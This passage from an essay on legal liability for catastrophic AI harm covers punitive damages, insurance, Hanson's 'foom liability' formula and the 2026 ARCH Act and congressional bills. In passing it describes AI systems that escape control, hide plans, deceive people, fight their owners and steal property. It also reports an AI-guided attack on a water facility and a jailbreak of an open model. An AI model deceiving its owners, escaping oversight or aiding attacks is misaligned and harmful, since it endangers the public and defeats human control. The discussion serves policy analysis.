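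Weil thinks legislation might solve the constitutional problem by giving developers clear notice of what they could owe. This would meet one of the Court's concerns, that defendants get fair warning of how severe a penalty might be. Notice seems less useful against *Philip Morris*, where the Court reasoned in part that a company can't defend itself against claims by unknown victims, some of whom might have known that smoking was dangerous. That defense wouldn't work against the victims of extinction, so the Court might make an exception, but a developer would be right to doubt it. And if developers expect judges to strike the awards down, the awards won't deter them.

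### Would negligence do better?

Ramakrishnan instead concludes from the problem of insolvency that courts should prefer negligence. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. As with Shavell's judgment-proof firms, only negligence liability gives the developer a reason to choose the less harmful release.

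In Ramakrishnan's second example, a developer has assets of $5 billion, and its model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk.

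The table adds the cost of each regime to the expected damage. Its last column combines strict liability with Weil's punitive damages and assumes a 50% chance of a warning shot.

| Safety regime | Cost to everyone | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost with Weil's damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 million | $100 million | $2,600 million |
| Basic ($10 million) | $2,010 million | $60 million | $2,010 million |
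| Advanced ($50 million) | $1,050 million | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | $400 million | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive regime would be best for society as a whole, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Negligence would do better than strict liability if a court accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care. The developer would then spend $50 million on the advanced regime and owe nothing, rather than choose the basic regime and expect to lose $60 million.

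But on these numbers, a negligence rule would not lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million. Even with no precautions, the developer expects to lose only $100 million (2% of $5 billion), so it would not spend $200 million to escape liability. A court that applied the Hand formula correctly would still require the comprehensive regime, because moving to it from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected damage. The developer would then ignore the requirement and choose the basic regime, as it would under strict liability. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if the court requires less care than the formula does.

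Uncertainty about how a court will rule also reduces the advantage. If a developer that adopts the advanced regime still has a 40% chance of losing in court, it does no better than it would under the basic one.

Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's top lawyer can tell its executives that better testing may save the business from bankruptcy, whereas under strict liability the lawyer has no such argument. This is plausible, though the lawyer's argument would encourage only precautions that the executives think they can afford.

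Weil's punitive damages do better than either rule in this example because they make the comprehensive regime the cheapest choice for the developer. But if the chance of the warning shot were 1% instead of 50%, the developer would go back to the basic regime.

### Insurance that scales with capability

In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil still combined punitive damages with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required cover accordingly. The developer could release the model if it found an insurer willing to sell that much cover at a price it could afford, or if it had enough capital to pay for that harm itself.

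Suppose a model could do up to $10 billion of damage, and an insurer puts the chance of that at 1% a year. The premium would be at least $100 million a year. If better safeguards halved the chance, the developer would save about $50 million a year, without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit. Insurance also affects developers who think the dangers are imaginary. They will ignore the threat of damages, but they can't ignore a more cautious insurer who refuses to cover the model.

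The difficulty is again the size of the harm. At $10 million per life, a $10 billion policy covers 1,000 deaths. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) warns that damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars if, for example, an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed. Because nobody would be alive to make a claim after extinction, an insurer would charge for that risk only if its policies also covered punitive damages for near misses. Weil and his co-authors think insurers might eventually cover such damages, but some states, including California, don't allow companies to insure against them.

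Another way to raise money is to make developers pay for one another's disasters, as American reactor owners do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes one such proposal, "shared residual liability", which would give every company a reason to share safety technology with its competitors. It would still raise far less than $80 quadrillion. Weil estimates that holding several defendants jointly liable increases the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten. He also rejects a liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, because regulators know how to make reactors safe but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe.

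### Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal before Weil, in Hanson's *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes control before its owners notice anything wrong. Hanson thought that for every disaster like this there would probably be many near misses, such as a system that tried to hide its plans and failed. He suggested strict liability, compulsory insurance and damages set by a formula:

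$$D = (M + H) \times F^{\,n}$$

Here $H$ is the harm to the victims, and $M$ and $F$ are numbers chosen in advance. The exponent $n$ is the number of these eight conditions that helped cause the harm: the system was improving itself, it acted as an agent, it could do a wide range of tasks, it intentionally deceived people, its owners were negligent, its values changed greatly, it fought its owners for control, and it stole property.

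Suppose a legislature sets $M$ at $10 million and $F$ at 3. If the drug-trial system caused $10 million in harm and met two of the conditions, by acting as an agent and deceiving people, its developer would owe $180 million. The developer of a system that caused the same harm and met all eight would owe about $131 billion.

The jury wouldn't have to estimate the chance of extinction, and developers could work out roughly what they might owe. But the legislature would still have to judge the danger when it chose $F$. If it chose 10 instead of 3, the worst case would cost $2 quadrillion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about extinction from AI, said he could see the rule helping if it applied worldwide.

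Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives every condition equal weight, and many of them are matters of degree, so a dispute over whether a system was "sort of" improving itself could triple the award. He prefers to base the award directly on the expected harm, even if juries can only estimate it roughly. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested a compromise in which experts would design a simple formula that approximates Weil's and legislators would write it into law. Weil liked the idea but didn't think anyone yet knew enough to do it.

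A reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, also called *Foom Liability* (2023), supports compulsory cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories. The author guesses that this would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive, and sees only a 5% chance that it would produce an important safety benefit, partly because companies would find ways around the definition of risky research. The author worries less about a laboratory that knows its model might kill everyone, since the people running it would die too, than about an overconfident laboratory whose insurer sees a 5% chance that the model will start a minor war. The insurer would charge for the risk of war, and if the precautions against war also made extinction less likely, nobody would have to put a price on extinction.

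## The ARCH Act and other bills of 2026

A legislature can declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous without applying the test that courts must use, which judges developed for explosives and reservoirs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) takes this approach. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published it in July 2026 as a model bill, with a blank for the adopting state's name.

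Section 5 would make developing, training and releasing a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law. A developer would be liable for all "catastrophic harm" its model caused, however careful the developer had been. Courts would not need to decide whether the risk was highly significant or whether reasonable care could have removed it. They also would not need to consider common usage, so the rule would still apply if dangerous capabilities became widespread, as Ramakrishnan expects.

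A company counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The definition also covers anyone who controls such a company by managing its AI work day to day, but not passive investors. A parent company that managed this work day to day therefore couldn't avoid liability by putting its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets.

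A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause a catastrophe. Like Lord Bingham's test in *Transco*, this definition does not require an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

The bill has no exception for deliberate misuse. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, gives help with a bioweapon as an example of what the law should cover. Under the bill, the families in the earlier pathogen case would not have to deal with the Restatement's wording about reasonable care by all actors, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths.

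Developers also couldn't argue in their defence that the model had acted on its own. California has already abolished that defence with AB 316. But that law does not impose strict liability, and according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Who pays along the chain

When several companies have worked on the same model, the ARCH Act makes each frontier developer in this "chain of development" liable for the whole loss, unless its contribution was too remote. The developers can then divide the cost among themselves according to how much each contributed to the harm.

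Suppose one frontier developer builds a model, a second retrains it extensively, and the retrained model causes $2 billion in property damage. A court finds the second developer 70% responsible. The victims can still collect the full $2 billion from the first developer, which can then recover $1.4 billion from the second. If the second developer is bankrupt, the first bears that loss instead of the victims.

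A start-up that adapted the model further would not be liable under the Act unless it had itself done a training run above the limit. The exemption also covers cloud providers, resellers, universities, ordinary users and businesses that deploy the model. Other laws still apply to them, so victims could sue a careless deployer for negligence.

Developers could not use contracts to undo this arrangement. The Act would void any clause that made a customer reimburse a frontier developer for its liability, and victims could sue even if they had accepted terms of service that required arbitration. The drafters are concerned that large developers push liability onto small firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

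That concern is reasonable, but the ban also protects customers who behave badly. If a water company ignored the developer's instructions, gave an agent full control of its pumps and poisoned 100 people, the developer would be strictly liable and couldn't enforce a promise by the water company to cover the cost. The Act's right of contribution applies only against other developers.

A separate rule covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or modify a copy. The developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version, but only for five years after release. If a company published a model in January 2027 and somebody used it to make a pathogen in February 2032, this clause would not cover any resulting deaths.

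The five-year limit is hard to justify by the danger alone, because nobody can recall copies of the weights once they are released. Perhaps the drafters assumed that after five years newer models would be better at causing the same harm. A developer that keeps its weights private gets no such limit, even though it can update its safeguards or switch the model off.

### Ninety-nine deaths

The ARCH Act has no threshold for probability or care, but it does have thresholds for harm. Strict liability applies only if at least one of these happens:

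- a model kills 100 or more people;
- it seriously injures 500 or more;
- it does more than $1 billion of property damage;
- it significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or something similarly important to the state.

For deaths and injuries, the harm can come from one event or from all of a single developer's models over twelve months. Property damage also accumulates over twelve months. In the cases below, the developer has taken reasonable care and no infrastructure has failed.

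| Harm within twelve months | Strict liability under the Act's own rule? |
|---|---|
| 99 deaths | No |
| 100 deaths | Yes |
| 99 deaths, 499 serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage | No |
| No deaths or injuries, and $1.01 billion of property damage | Yes |
| 60 deaths from one company's model and 60 from another's, in unrelated accidents | No |

If courts award $10 million per death, a careful developer whose model kills $n$ people, and does no other harm, owes

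$$\text{damages} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n < 100 \\ n \times \$10\text{ million} & \text{if } n \geq 100 \end{cases}$$

The developer therefore pays nothing for the first 99 deaths and $1 billion for the hundredth. A blaster, by contrast, has to pay for damage as small as a cracked wall.

This gives developers an odd incentive. A model with a 10% chance each year of killing 99 people causes 9.9 deaths a year on average, and its careful developer expects to pay nothing. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people causes 0.1 deaths a year on average, and its developer expects to pay $1 million a year. Only the second developer faces strict liability, even though its model is much safer.

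The families of the 99 could make one promising argument, that they are suing under the ordinary common-law rule, which has no minimum number of victims. Section 5(a) declares frontier development abnormally dangerous under the common law without mentioning catastrophic harm, and section 8 preserves every other legal claim. The company would reply that this reading makes the thresholds nearly pointless. It could also quote the supporters' summary, in which the activity is ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm".

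The text of section 5(a) alone better supports the families' reading, but the company's reading fits the title and purpose of the Act. A court could adopt either reading, and a legislature could settle the question by adding one sentence. The summary's version would be a strange way to classify an activity, since blasting is abnormally dangerous even when it hurts nobody.

If that argument failed, the families could still sue for negligence or under product liability law. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill for such cases, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), would treat a frontier developer as a manufacturer and list the factors that make a model defective. Under that bill, victims would have to prove a defect, which the ARCH Act's supporters describe as a significant hurdle.

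A threshold makes sense because limiting strict liability to catastrophes should keep it from applying to the many small decisions about a model's answers that worried Ramakrishnan.

But the twelve-month rule partly defeats this purpose. If a chatbot has a billion users and its mistakes kill one in ten million of them each year, it causes 100 deaths. The developer is strictly liable for all of them, although no disaster has occurred and each user faced a tiny risk. A less popular chatbot that is twice as dangerous to each user might never reach the threshold.

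Liability for scattered deaths would also be hard to prove. Each family would have to show that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths in the same year, probably in different places and for different reasons. The Act is meant to spare victims from having to prove what happened inside a secretive laboratory, and it does so for a single disaster such as a pandemic. When deaths are scattered, families would avoid that difficult question about the company's conduct but would have to prove what caused a hundred separate deaths.

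### Paying for a catastrophe

The ARCH Act does not require developers to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets, and it creates no compensation fund, even though its supporters' summary describes harm so large that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb" it. The victims of a judgment-proof developer could therefore win in court and still not collect most of the damages. Joint liability helps only if a richer developer worked on the same model. The Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, requires reactor owners to contribute to compensation even for accidents they had nothing to do with.

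The ARCH Act also has no provision for harm that leaves no claimants. It contains no charge for the risk itself and nothing like Weil's punitive damages. A near miss does not count as catastrophic harm. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports one that Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos described at a Senate hearing. An AI model guided an attacker into a water facility's control network, where the attacker made more than 2,800 attempts to get past its logins. The model's developer owes nothing under the Act unless such an attack seriously disrupts the water supply or does enough damage in some other way.

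A state's attorney general could ask for an injunction, but it is unclear whether one could be used before a disaster. Section 5 makes developers pay for catastrophic harm but doesn't prohibit any conduct, so there may be no violation to stop until the harm has happened. The attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit where critical infrastructure is involved. Five million dollars is 0.5% of the $1 billion a developer would owe for 100 deaths.

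### Proposals in Congress

The closest federal proposal is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc, and would help third parties sue when AI agents injure them. Published accounts mention no minimum number of victims. Hugging Face might therefore have a claim under the CLAIM Act, although the theft of its data falls far below the ARCH Act's thresholds. Targeted News Service lists the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft released on 7 October 2026, so Trahan was inviting comments and had not yet introduced it.

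The main Senate proposal relies on fault. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. That law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to. Under their AI Agent Accountability Act, as 葉 describes it, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

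When he announced the bill, Hawley described a narrower rule that would make companies liable for "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious danger, so it is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards. The difference could decide a case like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had tried to isolate its test from the internet, which is good evidence against recklessness, but a jury might still find that its precautions were inadequate. Under either standard, a careful developer would not be liable. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill.

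Murphy said that executives could go to prison under the Senate bill. That threat could deter them even when their company has too little money to pay damages, which is an advantage over strict liability. But a prosecutor would have to prove fault, and no court would be left to hold the trial after a terminal catastrophe.

Hawley had already joined Richard Durbin, a Democrat, in sponsoring a product liability bill, which Durbin introduced on 29 September 2025 and which went to the Judiciary Committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would let people sue both developers and deployers in federal court. Claims about a model's design would require a failure of reasonable care, but a developer could be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken "all possible care", as Leake &amp; Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. This strict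 liability would apply to defective products, not to the activity of building frontier models.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, would limit when the government could block a model and is not a liability rule. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that officials could act only against imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion of damage, although some headlines referred to 50 deaths.

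| Proposal | Type of rule | What triggers it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Strict liability | Catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths | Model bill for states, July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Strict liability | Harm by an AI agent | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Fault, with criminal penalties | Hacking by an AI agent | Introduced in the Senate, according to Graham |
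| AI LEAD Act | Partly fault, partly strict | Harm from a defective AI product | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | Government power to block a model | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | Draft shown to lawmakers |

Anthropic's threshold applies before harm occurs, so it could in principle prevent a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. But it requires the danger to be imminent. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, yet officials might be unable to show that the danger was imminent. A model about to kill 40 people would pose an imminent danger, but one too small to meet the threshold. Plaintiffs who seek an injunction before any harm have much the same difficulty showing imminence.

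Critics accused Anthropic of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. That goes too far, because a death threshold for when the government may block a model doesn't excuse the developer from paying for deaths below it, but the critics are right that the threshold matters. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a House bill from July would give the government a broader power to shut down or restrict risky models.

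### Small firms, open models and China

Supporters of the ARCH Act argue that it would give developers a strong reason to make models safe before release, and that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. They also write that the most powerful AI companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care. This is a weaker argument for strict liability, because a company that doesn't take reasonable care is already liable for negligence if the victims can prove it. Their argument that the danger remains even with safeguards is stronger. At the Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, although he thought existing tort law could deal with some cases.

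Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who shares the White House's preference for existing law over new rules, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that describes strict liability. But existing law mostly requires fault, and few precedents show how careful an AI company has to be, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

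Other proposals would limit developers' liability. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. It also warns Congress against open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed giving developers immunity when professionals such as doctors use their products, as long as the developers publish certain information about their models. According to PYMNTS, this disclosure is meant to inform the professionals who rely on the model. It would do little for a stranger injured by the model.

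The ARCH Act exempts nearly all small firms, so they have less to fear from it than from many liability laws. They might still pay more for access to frontier models, or lose access to some, if developers raised prices to cover the risk or stopped serving riskier customers.

The effect on open models could be much greater. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safety restrictions, and the developer can't stop them. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they have these benefits. The ARCH Act would not ban open models, but a company might decide not to publish one if it had to pay for catastrophes that other people caused with it over five years. Whether that would be a loss depends on the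 model. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, discouraging its publication is arguably the purpose of the law.

Republicans at the Senate hearing were more worried about China. Rick Scott said the United States had to stay competitive, and Joni Ernst did not want it to fall behind. This is not a very strong general objection to strict liability for catastrophes, because a company whose models never cause a catastrophe pays no damages under the ARCH Act. If catastrophes are likely enough to make liability expensive, that is a reason to slow down.

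The objection is much stronger for open models. A state could apply the ARCH Act to a Chinese developer whose model people used within its borders, but it might be unable to collect the money. 葉 reports that a British security company got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If an American business built an agent on such a model and the agent caused a catastrophe, the ARCH Act would exempt the business and leave the victims with a claim against the model's Chinese developer. American developers would face a cost that their Chinese competitors could often avoid, and American businesses would have a reason to switch to Chinese models.

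The AI LEAD Act would partly address this problem by requiring foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States. Victims would then know whom to serve with a lawsuit; difficulty serving the defendant helped defeat the case against CERN. They would still need to find assets that an American court could reach. Making American deployers liable whenever the developer couldn't pay would protect victims better, but it would shift liability back to the small firms that the ARCH Act was written to protect.

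Congress might also stop states from passing the ARCH Act. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft that Trahan helped write, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Hujber notes that the draft would leave common-law remedies in place. A state law declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous would probably count as targeting it, but a state court could reach the same conclusion in an ordinary lawsuit by applying the common law.
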